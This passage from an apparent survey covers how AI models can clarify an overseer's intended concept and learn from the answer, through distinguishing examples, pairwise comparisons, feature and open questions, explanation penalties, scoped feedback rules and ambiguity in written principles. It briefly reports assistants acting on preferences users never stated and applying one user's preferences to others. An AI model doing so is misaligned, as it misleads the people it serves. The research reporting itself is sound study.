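Suppose the model with the tank photographs has four candidates, "tank", "sunny day", "bright picture" and "tank on a sunny day", and gives each a probability of 0.25, so it has 2 bits of uncertainty. It could show the overseer a bright photograph of an empty field on a sunny day and ask whether it belongs in the same pile as the first tank pictures. An overseer who meant "sunny day" or "bright picture" would say yes, and one who meant either of the other two would say no. Each answer leaves two equally likely candidates, so the model gains 1 bit of information.

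Naming all four and asking which one is right would yield the full 2 bits if the answer were reliable. But "sunny day" and "bright picture" sound alike, and someone who wants tanks might choose "tank on a sunny day" because every tank they have shown the model stood in the sun. Suppose people choose correctly 70% of the time and pick each of the wrong options 10% of the time. The information gain is the uncertainty about the answer minus the part of it that comes from mistakes:

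$$2-\Big(0.7\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.7}+3\times0.1\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.1}\Big)\approx 0.64\text{ bits}$$

Labelling the photograph now gives the model more information than naming the concepts, even if people mislabel one photograph in twenty, which reduces the information from each label to 0.71 bits. Naming the concepts would match a perfectly reliable label only if people chose correctly from the list about 81% of the time.

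A second photograph could show a tank in bright snow under a cloudy sky. It separates "tank" from "tank on a sunny day" and also "bright picture" from "sunny day", so the two labels together identify the concept. If one label in twenty is wrong, the two labels yield 1.43 bits. People choosing from the list would have to be correct about 91% of the time to provide as much information. However, the overseer has to judge two pictures, and somebody has to find or make them.

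The model could also ask whether it matters if the sun is out, to separate the two candidates that mention the sun from the two that don't. But a person who meant "bright picture" could reasonably say yes, since sunshine makes pictures brighter. If half of such people say yes, the question yields 0.70 bits.

The table shows what each form of question demands of the person.

| Form | Example | What the person has to do |
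|---|---|---|
| Name the candidates | "Do you mean tanks, sunny days, bright pictures, or tanks on sunny days?" | Understand every description and tell it from the others |
| Show a discriminating example | "Does this sunny, empty field belong in the first pile?" | Judge one case, which may be an odd one |
| Compare two behaviours | "Which of these two ways of sorting the pictures is better?" | Weigh all the differences between them at once |
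| Ask about a feature | "Does the weather matter?" | Know what affects their own judgement, and what the model means by the feature |
| Ask an open question | "What should the network look for?" | Put the intention into words unaided |

Naming the candidates also depends on accurate concept descriptions. The open question lets the person answer "military vehicles", which isn't on the model's list.

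### Showing a case that separates the candidates

People who can't judge a precise rule can often judge a case. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, built a learner on this principle in November 2026. A temporal specification is a rule about the order of events, written in a formal logic. For example, a service robot should deliver each object it picks up before it picks up another:

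$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{pickup}\to\mathbf{X}(\neg\text{pickup}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{deliver})\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "always", $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". Earlier learners show the teacher a formula like this and ask whether it is exactly right. If it isn't, they ask for a sequence of events that proves it wrong. Roy and Huang avoid such questions because a non-expert can't be expected to know whether a formula captures exactly what they want.

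Their learner keeps every formula, up to a size limit, that fits the answers so far. It takes one as its current hypothesis, picks another, and searches for a sequence of events that only one of the two allows. In one run, the hypothesis required a delivery at some point after every pickup but allowed several pickups in a row. The learner therefore asked about "pick up, pick up, deliver". The teacher rejected it, which eliminated the hypothesis and every other formula that allowed that sequence.

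If no sequence separates two formulas, they express the same rule in different words, and the learner drops one of them without asking. Questions in plain language need a similar check, so that the overseer isn't asked to choose between "sunny day" and "day with sunshine". Roy and Huang also tested a shortcut that compared the hypothesis with only three rivals at a time, starting with those that behaved most like it. The three were often rewordings of the hypothesis, and the learner stopped before finding the right rule in 36 of 100 runs.

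When the learner compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a rule equivalent to the right one in all 180 runs, which covered 36 rules. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in simulated environments that limited what could happen. These averages include ten labels per run for a random starting sample. The numbers are small for a learner that sometimes generated five million formulas, but a label that splits the candidates evenly halves the list, so 22 such labels could separate four million.

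In Roy and Huang's study, a program gave all the answers and made no mistakes. One wrong label from a human teacher would permanently remove the right formula from the list. Roy and Huang leave human users and wrong labels to future work.

The learner can also ask for a hint in words, such as whether something required is missing. Using correct hints about the type of problem to shorten the list of formulas saved 10% of the labels in one setting and 16% in the other. When the hints were wrong, success fell from 100 to 74 runs out of 100 in the first setting and from 80 to 43 out of 80 in the second. Using the hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first was safe even when they were wrong, but it saved almost no labels. A model that doubts whether its overseer understood a worded question can likewise rely on the answer and save time, or use it as a guide and confirm it with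 examples.

Examples also have limits. *Programming Not Only by Example* (Peleg, Shoham and Yahav, 2017) studies them in a tool that writes short programs. Suppose a programmer wants a program that finds the most frequent pair of letters in a text, and gives the tool a few texts with the right answers. One of the tool's proposals picks the pair that comes first alphabetically, which happens to be right for every text so far. The programmer can see at once that alphabetical order is irrelevant. But if the tool accepts only examples, the programmer has to invent a text whose most frequent pair comes late in the alphabet, such as "xyzzzy". It would be easier to tell the tool not to use alphabetical order.

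Peleg and colleagues proved that examples sometimes cannot rule out an unwanted part of a program. They had 32 developers try giving examples, marking parts of the program as good or bad, or both. The developers strongly preferred marking parts, and spent much less time on each round when they did. But those who could only mark parts sometimes needed more rounds, and were more likely to accept a wrong program, so Peleg and colleagues recommended offering both options. The developers could read the program they were judging, whereas the overseer of a neural network has to rely on concept descriptions.

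### Comparing two behaviours

Many intentions involve a balance between several things, and a yes-or-no label may give little information about that balance. Someone who wants a robot to carry coffee safely may be unable to say how far it should stay from a laptop, but can watch two movements and choose the better one. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu present a method for choosing which two movements to show.

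In their example, a person first demonstrates how to carry the mug. They take care to avoid the laptop but pay little attention to how close the mug comes to people. The robot learns a reward of the form

$$R_w(\xi)=\sum_l w_l\,\phi_l(\xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a movement, $\phi_l(\xi)$ measures feature $l$, such as the distance to the laptop, and the weight $w_l$ is how much that feature matters. The demonstrations give a good estimate of the laptop's weight and a misleading one for the distance to people. A robot that starts from these estimates has to spend its first questions undoing the mistake.

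The method begins by sorting the features into three groups. An earlier technique by the same researchers uses the variation in the demonstrations to tell which features the person taught well and which are underspecified. A language model identifies irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table. The robot then replaces its estimates with an *informed prior*, a new starting distribution over the weights:

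$$P(w)\propto\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,(w-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda\,(w-\mu)\Big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the best guess for each weight and $\Lambda$ is the confidence in those guesses. Features the person taught well keep the guesses and confidence that came from the demonstrations. For underspecified features the confidence is zero, so the distribution over their weights is flat. For irrelevant features the guess is zero, and the confidence in it increases with the language model's certainty that the feature doesn't matter.

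The robot next picks the pair of movements with the highest information gain. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, so it tends to pick movements that differ in those features. In the coffee example, one movement would pass close to a person and the other would stay farther away.

The person may still choose for another reason, perhaps because one movement holds the mug straighter. To prevent this, the robot can say that it is unsure about the distance to people and ask the person to concentrate on that. The method represents attention with a number $\beta_l$ for each feature in its model of how people choose between movements $A$ and $B$:

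$$P(A)=\frac{e^{\sum_l\beta_l w_l\phi_l(A)}}{e^{\sum_l\beta_l w_l\phi_l(A)}+e^{\sum_l\beta_l w_l\phi_l(B)}}$$

Without an explanation, every feature has the same $\beta$. With one, $\beta$ is zero for every feature except the ones the robot named.

Merker and colleagues tested the informed prior in two simulated scenes, with 20 choices of one or two underspecified features. They used the learned reward to select movements and scored those movements by the true reward. The informed prior scored on average 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten than the standard method, which starts from the demonstrations alone. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a utensil past a stove. In that case, the demonstrations had taught the robot too little about both its distance from a person and whether it was pointing the utensil at them.

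A version that corrected only the irrelevant features did better than the standard method but worse than the full one. Much of the improvement therefore came from discarding what the robot had wrongly learned about the underspecified features. But when the method mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it discarded a good estimate and started from a worse one.

In simulation with one underspecified feature, the explanations helped during the first few questions, but the score later declined. A person who looks only at the distance to people never reveals how much it matters compared with the distance to the laptop. The weight for people kept growing as the answers came in, and the other weights shrank because the method limits their overall size. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they haven't tested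 this.

The researchers tested the explanations with 12 people in the coffee scene. Each person made 80 comparisons, 20 for each combination of the standard or informed prior with or without an explanation. In each set of 20, the distance to the laptop was underspecified in ten comparisons and the distance to the human in the other ten. The researchers told participants the goals were to keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and the human, and showed them three movements that were good by the true reward.

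The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both $p<0.001$), and each helped more when the other was present ($p=0.002$). Participants also found questions with an explanation easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and reported a lower workload. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and they didn't clearly prefer the explanations. The two versions with explanations had average ranks of 2.08 and 2.17 (1 is best, 4 is worst), and the two without had 2.75 and 3.00, but the difference was not significant with 12 participants. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without help.

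The effects on the learned reward were large for such a small study, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers gave the robot the correct sorting of the features, which it would normally have to work out. They also told participants what to want, so the study shows that the questions help people convey a goal they already have, but not that the same questions would uncover a preference nobody had stated.

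Merker and colleagues also compared these participants with 12 others who had corrected a robot by guiding its arm by hand. On a standard questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for those who compared movements and 31.7 for those who guided the arm. Excluding physical demand, their workloads were 20.1 and 22.7 respectively, which is not a significant difference. Choosing between two movements saves people the effort of moving a robot's arm, but there is no evidence that it takes less thought.

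### Asking whether something matters

An answer about a feature can change how a model treats every example. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* (Bobu, Paxton and colleagues, 2021) compared questions about features with requests for labels, using a robot that learned nine spatial concepts, such as "near", "above" and "upright". The robot could ask for a label ("is the mug near the can?"), request a demonstration in which the person arranges the objects, or ask about a feature ("does the size of the objects matter?"). If the person said no, the robot removed the objects' sizes from its input before it learned anything else.

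Three feature questions made the robot learn all nine concepts faster, whether its examples came from labels or demonstrations. For most concepts, demonstrations were more useful than labels of random arrangements, because random arrangements rarely show the concept. For example, two objects placed at random are rarely one above the other. But an expert needed ten minutes to give 100 demonstrations and two minutes to give 100 labels. By choosing its label questions more carefully, the robot could reach about 80% accuracy with 500 labels, which would also take the expert ten minutes.

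A program supplied the answers in these experiments, so the results show how much a correct answer about a feature helps, but not how often people would give one. Bobu and colleagues note that asking about a feature only works if the feature means something to the person.

A robot can similarly ask whether it may change something in its surroundings. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. Other routes involve opening a door, and some of those also involve moving a box that might contain something fragile. The robot treats every change as forbidden unless the user has permitted it, but asking about everything in the building would overwhelm the user.

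It therefore works out first which permissions could ever change its best plan. In the example, one of the boxes and one of the doors are never on a route it would choose, so it never asks about them. If it can ask about only a few of the others, it picks the question $q$ with the smallest *maximum regret*:

$$\text{MR}(q)=\max_{q',\,c}\big[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the set of changes the user would allow, $u(q,c)$ is the value of the best safe plan after the robot asks $q$, and $q'$ is any other question about the same number of things.

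Suppose the robot already has a slow, safe route and can ask about one thing. Permission to cross the carpet would save ten minutes, and permission to open the door would save four. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user would have allowed only the door, and the robot misses a saving of four minutes. If it asks about the door, it could miss a saving of ten, so under the rule it asks about the carpet.

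Choosing a question by its value of information can give a different result from choosing by maximum regret. If there is a 10% chance that the user would allow the dirty carpet and a 90% chance that they would allow the open door, asking about the carpet saves one minute on average and asking about the door saves 3.6. Maximum regret ignores these probabilities, so it suits a robot that has no trustworthy estimates of them, but a robot that has such estimates would waste questions by using it.

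Sometimes the robot starts without a route it knows to be safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) looked for a way to find one, or show that none exists, with the fewest questions. Suppose there are two routes. Both require opening the same door, which the user allows with probability 0.5, and each also requires a change of its own, which the user allows with probability 0.6. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, compared with 2.24 if the robot picks a route and asks first about the change the user is more likely to allow. Starting with the door takes fewer questions because a refusal rules out both routes. Similarly, a model choosing between concepts could ask first about an assumption that several of its plans share.

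The interactive concept bottleneck models of Chauhan and colleagues ask about features of a single image, and some of these questions cost more than others. On a chest X-ray, anyone can see whether the patient has a support device, while some other signs need a radiologist. The model scores each concept $i$ that it hasn't yet asked about:

$$\text{score}_i=\alpha\,U_i+\beta\,I_i-\gamma\,q_i$$

In the score for concept $i$, $U_i$ is the model's uncertainty about the concept, $I_i$ is how much the answer is expected to change the probability of the model's current prediction, and $q_i$ is the cost of asking. The model asks about the concept with the highest score, updates its prediction and recalculates the scores, repeating this until it has spent its budget. Chauhan and colleagues choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that work best on a separate set of images. Because the score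 adds uncertainty to influence, a concept can rank highly when the model is very unsure of it, even if the answer would make no difference to the prediction.

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of choosing which concept to ask about next. On bird photographs, the model had to ask about 43 randomly chosen concepts to halve its errors, but only 12 if it started with the ones it was least sure of. On images of skin conditions, choosing the concept expected to change the prediction most worked better, though the advantage over random choice was smaller.

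The advantage also shrank when each question covered a group of related attributes. Halving the errors then took 11 of the 28 groups when they were chosen at random, and 7 when they were chosen by uncertainty. This is probably the fairer comparison for human use, because a person who says what colour the wing is settles a whole set of yes-or-no attributes, and would find it odd to be asked separately about blue, brown and grey. The answers came from the labels in the datasets, so Shin and colleagues didn't measure whether people find some concepts harder to judge than others.

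### Open questions and words with several meanings

The model can use these closed questions only if it already knows what to ask about, but an open question lets the person raise something new. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared open and closed questions in an early test of a language model as interviewer. GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes and then predicted their judgements about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about examples it had made up. Other participants wrote instructions for the model or labelled existing articles. The study had 388 participants.

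No form was best in every area. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written instructions in all three areas, although the result for stealing bread was not statistically significant. Open questions did particularly well for articles, where they clearly beat labelling. Across the three kinds of question, the model's questions beat written instructions in six of ten comparisons of final predictions, and in seven when the score also rewarded speed. Participants generally found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less demanding than writing instructions.

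For email addresses, written instructions led to slightly worse predictions than no information about the person. This may have been chance, but some participants had misdescribed their own preferences. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". Current models are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, but they would still have received the wrong instruction. A model could have caught the mistake by then asking about an address that tested the instruction, such as a university address.

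Sometimes the overseer has not settled on a meaning. A teacher who wants "original" essays might be thinking of new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure, and may not have decided which. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such a quality a *soft attribute* and measure its softness by how many ways its description can be read. In a study they published in October 2026, 62 people interpreted and rated descriptions of school essays, such as "the ideas should be well argued". Descriptions that drew more distinct interpretations were also rated softer (correlation 0.73). But people often rated the same description differently, so one that seems clear to one overseer may seem vague to another.

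Their system, AttriFy, estimates softness before it chooses a question. A language model writes ten ways to measure the quality, and the system calculates how much they differ in meaning. The result runs from 1, if all ten are the same, to 10, if they have nothing in common, and the system converts it to a scale from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, the system asks a narrowing question, such as whether "novel" refers to methods or findings. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a way to compute the quality and then asks for clarification. At 30 or below, it proposes a way to compute the quality and invites the person to add something or change the topic. It also uses open questions to bring up aspects the person hasn't mentioned.

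Holter and colleagues had 32 people use both AttriFy and an ordinary chat assistant that proposed measures at every step. The participants felt equally able to express and clarify what they meant with both. For a similar task, 12 would choose AttriFy, 16 would choose the chat assistant, and four had no preference. AttriFy produced 8.8 measures per person, compared with 11.2 for the chat assistant, and there were fewer near-duplicates among the measures that participants accepted. Some participants found AttriFy's questions useful for working out what they valued, but one complained that it got stuck on an issue they didn't care about.

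More questions didn't reliably narrow the meaning. Within a topic, estimated softness fell after 48% of the follow-up answers and rose after 46%. One participant began with "strong reasoning", then asked for empirical evidence, then for credible peer-reviewed sources, and then for the findings to be well integrated, and estimated softness rose from 39 to 62. The participant probably knew better what they wanted by the end, but each requirement added more ways to compute the concept. A model that expects every answer to reduce its uncertainty would misjudge a conversation like this, so it needs to draw up a new list of candidate meanings after each reply.

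Participants accepted about nine in ten of the measures either system proposed. Holter and colleagues then ran the resulting functions on 200 essays. Most of the functions only looked for words from a fixed list, and 38% of them gave a zero to more than half the essays.

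## Learning from the answer

Suppose the model asks which concept the overseer meant, and the overseer answers, "tanks, not bright pictures". The answer alone changes nothing inside the network, which still gives brightness nine times as much influence as shape. Developers could add a photograph of a tank under a dark sky, label it "tank" and train until the network classifies it correctly. But, as Chew and Wang warned, a large network can memorise that photograph as an exception, which corrects its output for that picture without changing its concept.

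### Turning a correction into new examples

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes CAIPI, a method that tries to correct the concept. As in ordinary active learning, the learner picks an example to ask about, but it also predicts the label and explains its prediction. The explanation comes from LIME, a program that varies parts of the example, such as words or regions of a picture, and fits a simple formula to the resulting predictions. LIME limits the formula to a few parts and highlights them.

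The person sees the example, the prediction and the highlighted parts. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the right label. If the prediction and the explanation are both right, they do nothing. CAIPI adds a step for predictions that are right for the wrong reasons. For instance, if the network correctly outputs "tank" but the explanation highlights the sky, the person marks the sky as irrelevant. CAIPI then makes several copies of the photograph, changes the sky in each, keeps the label "tank", and retrains the network with the copies included.

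The two-number network shows why this works. Reversing the brightness of a tank picture changes its brightness and shape scores from (3, 1) to (−3, 1), and the network classified the reversed picture wrongly. To classify both pictures correctly, it needs a shape weight more than three times its brightness weight. The two pictures get the same total only if the brightness weight is zero.

The new sky can't also be sunny. Teso and Kersting suggest, among other replacements, using the same part of another training example from the same class. This would fail for the tanks, because every tank photograph has a sunny sky.

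They tested the copies on 70,000 small pictures of clothing, each with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, a network got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding three raised it to 85%. A program supplied a perfect correction for every training picture, far more corrections than a person would make.

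In another test, two rules about coloured pixels fitted every image equally well, so the labels gave no reason to prefer either. Corrections moved one classifier towards whichever rule the simulated person had in mind, but had little effect on another, which tends to spread its weight over many features and kept using both rules. So a correction can fail because of the kind of model, even if the person has made no mistake.

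### Penalising reliance on the wrong feature

Developers can also leave the examples alone and change the training objective. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, adapted an earlier loss of this kind. Leaving out some weights for unequal class sizes, it is

$$-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}+\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

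The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if picture $n$ belongs to class $k$ and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. In the second term, $h_{nd}$ is the network's activity at location $d$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person marked that location as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much a tiny change in that activity would change the predictions, so this term penalizes the network for being sensitive to locations it should ignore. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small.

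Their main test used pictures of sugar beet leaves, some infected with a fungus. A network given many wavelengths of light was 99% accurate, which made the researchers suspicious. The network was detecting infection largely from the nutrient gel around the leaf. A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, and the researchers penalised reliance on it in every picture. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 95%. When they replaced the background of the test pictures with an average value from the training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%, no better than guessing. With a different replacement value, the scores were closer, at 87% and 81%.

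A second network, given ordinary colour photographs, never fully stopped using the background under any of the settings the researchers tried. Its input lacked the wavelengths most useful for judging the leaf itself.

The penalty can also miss a network's reliance on brightness, because a derivative describes only tiny changes. The network's response to brightness might be a step, flat around 3 and around −3 and steep in between. The derivative is then near zero at every training photograph, and so is the penalty, yet changing the brightness from 3 to −3 still flips the answer. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) likewise warns that gradients at single inputs may not reliably suppress a shortcut. One of CAIPI's altered copies would reveal the step.

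### Whether the corrections hold

Recent tests suggest this difference matters. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that usually went with the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tested the networks on images in which the shortcut was random. Training on copies that showed only the clothing raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Penalties on the explanation raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they moved up to 14 points more of the explanation onto the clothing.

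The gains are modest and probably overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues set the strength of each correction using accuracy on the shifted test. Showing only the clothing helped less against the colour cast, which tints the clothing too. The mismatch between explanation and behaviour is more worrying for an overseer. An overseer can't rely on the explanation to check a correction, because training has just optimised that explanation to look right. Developers need to test the network on examples where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

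Corrections take effort, so it matters which examples the person sees. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance*, Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) propose asking about the examples with the most concentrated explanations, on the theory that a network learns an easy shortcut early and then relies on it heavily. They call this their most consistent strategy. It came first in three of eight comparisons and random choice came first in two, but results often varied by more than ten points between runs, so how best to choose examples is still an open question. Correcting every explanation gave clearer benefits. On one artificial dataset, it raised accuracy without the shortcut from 51–60% to 71–74%, depending on the network.

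A stronger result comes from penalising a concept inside the network instead of a region of the picture. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained a pretrained vision model on waterbirds and landbirds that always appeared on the matching background. They showed the model 64 other birds on both backgrounds and averaged the change in its internal activity, which gave a direction $v$ that stood for "background". Their simplest penalty is

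$$\langle\nabla s(z),v\rangle^2$$

where $z$ is the internal activity and $s$ is the model's score for a class. It is zero when a small change along $v$ leaves the score unchanged. With this and similar penalties, accuracy on the worst-handled group was between 93% and 97.7%, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

This comes close to carrying out the answer "birds, not backgrounds" directly. But when Fel and colleagues kept $v$ fixed, the model began to represent the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recalculating $v$ every 100 training steps largely solved this. In some other versions, a simple detector could no longer find the background, but a more flexible one could. So a developer who checks only the original direction could conclude that the model had dropped a concept it still used.

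### How far an answer reaches

When an overseer explains that "clear out" meant "delete", the explanation may apply to this archive, to all archives of old drafts, or to every later use of the phrase. Suppose the assistant assumes it applies to every later use. Deleting whatever the overseer wants cleared out then works for folders of drafts, but fails when the overseer asks it to clear out the signed contracts before an office move. The assistant has learned a new proxy concept from a correct answer to a sensible question, and it is less likely to ask this time because it believes the overseer has already settled the matter.

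The assistant can avoid this by treating the scope as uncertain too. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.3 to "only this archive", 0.5 to "archives of drafts" and 0.2 to "every use". Where the answer doesn't apply, it returns to its original probability of 0.8 for "delete". The probability of "delete" is then $0.7+0.3\times0.8=0.94$ for another archive of drafts and $0.2+0.8\times0.8=0.84$ for the contracts. With the earlier penalties of 5 for a mistake and 2 for a question, the assistant should delete without asking if this probability is at least 0.867, so it deletes the drafts and asks about the contracts. If the penalty for a mistake is 100, it should ask about both.

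Language models have tended to apply feedback too broadly. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, collected 100 instructions that applied only in some situations, such as leaving emojis out of emails to one's boss. Their method, C3PO, has a language model write some requests to which the feedback applies and others that are only similar. If the feedback is to answer Python questions with code alone, for example, a similar request is "Is Python or Julia more popular?" Training then changes the answers to the first group but preserves the original answers to the second group and to unrelated requests.

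The table compares C3PO with three other methods on Mistral 7B, a small language model. A perfect method would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second.

| Method | Followed the feedback where it applied | Changed answers where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Training only on cases where it applied | 0.33 | 0.52 |
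| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

In this experiment, a language model decided where each piece of feedback stopped applying, and nobody asked the person who gave it. A model could show the overseer one or two of the similar requests and ask whether the rule covers them, since the answers would help establish how far the rule extends.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each correction as a rule with its own scope, conditions and exceptions. A rule stays inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear. The system also prepares a check for each rule where it can, because remembering a correction was much easier than following it. On 19 coding tasks built from one person's past corrections, six models followed 32% of the relevant preferences with no record of them and 42.5% with an ordinary memory store. Putting all the rules in the prompt raised this to 55%, and scoped rules with checks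 raised it to 70%. In a larger test with simulated users, the method reduced violations for every model, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke a preference in 69% of the rounds on one benchmark.

A memory system can also record an answer the person never gave. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject to a passport. The memory system stored a preference for author-narrated audiobooks, and a model later acted on it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that apply one user's valid preference to other people or to a shared decision. The record format in *HabitusMem* (2026) offers some protection because it keeps the evidence, scope and current status beside each claim about the user, so a later reader can see that the user never replied to the suggestion.

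### When the answer is wrong or people disagree

Schramowski and colleagues point out that their method assumes faithful feedback, and that even scientists don't always know the reasons behind a correct prediction. A mistaken answer about a concept does more damage than a mistaken label. If a person wrongly marks the tank's gun as irrelevant and CAIPI makes five copies for each correction, the learner receives five examples that teach it to ignore guns. Teso and Kersting suggest giving such copies less weight when the person may be unreliable. Recording which answer produced each copy would also let developers remove the copies later.

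When two of the overseer's answers conflict, neither is necessarily a mistake. The overseer may have changed their mind, or each answer may hold in a different situation. Averaging the answers would lose that distinction, so the model should show the overseer both cases together and ask how they differ.

Disagreement between people needs similar care. Suppose ten overseers judge whether a burnt-out hull counts as a tank, and six say yes. If the question had a settled answer and each person independently made a mistake one time in twenty, exactly four would dissent in about one case in a thousand. More likely, the group has no shared boundary for "tank". A majority label would hide this from the model. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) instead trains a model to match the full spread of people's answers, which preserves the disagreement but doesn't determine what to do about the hull.

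Models can't reliably detect on their own where people disagree about a concept. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human labellers and found that agreement with another person fell from about 0.89 on texts where two people agreed to 0.66 on texts where they didn't. In image classification, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between a single model's uncertainty and human disagreement. A developer therefore needs answers from several people on at least a sample of cases to learn where they disagree.

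### Ambiguity in written principles

Developers also state their intentions as written principles, which readers can apply differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using 56 rules adapted from the published principles for Anthropic's Claude models. Five language models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

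Courts face the same problem and have conventions for reading statutes, twelve of which He and colleagues borrowed. One is to read the rule narrowly, by its text, and another is to read it broadly, by its purpose. On the five most divisive rules, the judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no convention to follow. How much the conventions helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. A developer who picks a convention is also choosing what the rule means, since narrow and broad readings sometimes led to opposite verdicts on the same reply.

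The other borrowed remedy is to rewrite the rule, as an agency does when it turns a vague law into regulations. In a study by He and colleagues, one model judged each reply twelve times, once under each convention, and another model proposed new wordings to reduce disagreement among the verdicts. The study measured disagreement by entropy, which here runs from 0 when all twelve verdicts agree to 1 when they split evenly. The table shows averages over 5,000 conversations held out for testing, with the rules shortened.

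| Original rule | Entropy | Revised rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | 0.265 | Don't promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy and property | 0.345 | Don't infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | 0.317 | Include nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
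| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.016 |

Most members of a seven-person panel saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions. The first three, however, turn a duty into a prohibition. For example, a rule to oppose torture becomes a rule not to promote it. A cake recipe doesn't oppose torture, so judges could disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it clearly meets the new one. Some of the improvement may come from ordinary conversations like this. A neutral description of torture would also meet the new rule but arguably break the old one, and only the people who wrote the rule can decide whether that difference matters.

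He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent interpretations don't necessarily match the rulemaker's intent. Twelve interpreters could agree perfectly on "bright picture" and still misread what the rulemaker meant. But their procedure finds the conversations on which interpretations differ most, and a developer could ask the rule's writers about a few of those before rewriting anything.

### Leaving a case undecided

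Sometimes another answer from the overseer won't help because the text leaves out a fact about the event. A definition of "protest" might require a minimum crowd, and a news report might not give the crowd's size. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) lets models label such a text "indeterminate" instead of forcing a yes or no. To settle the case, the model should look for another report or ask someone who was there.

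If overseers know the same facts and still disagree, asking more of them will mostly just show more precisely how they are split. The model should ask whoever has authority over the concept, such as the author of the rule, or keep a separate meaning for each person if their tasks don't overlap. It shouldn't rely on its own confidence to settle the disagreement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that models gave decisive but opposite answers about what an automatic checker could verify, and that one model could reverse its answer when the researchers only reworded the question.

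If nobody has authority or the authority hasn't decided, the model can keep its probabilities as they are and choose an action that is acceptable under every remaining reading. For example, an assistant clearing out drafts may find a contract with one signature missing. It can leave the contract where it is, delete the files that are clearly drafts, and tell the overseer which file it left and why, without needing to know whether the contract counts as a draft.

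## Training a model to ask

REVOIR determines at run time whether the model should ask, and it needs no training. A developer may instead want a model that asks out of habit. That takes deliberate training, because the usual training pushes assistants towards answering immediately.

### Why ratings of single replies discourage questions

Developers usually train an assistant to score well with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between two possible next replies. Clarifying questions tend to lose these comparisons because their benefit comes in a later reply, which the rater never sees.

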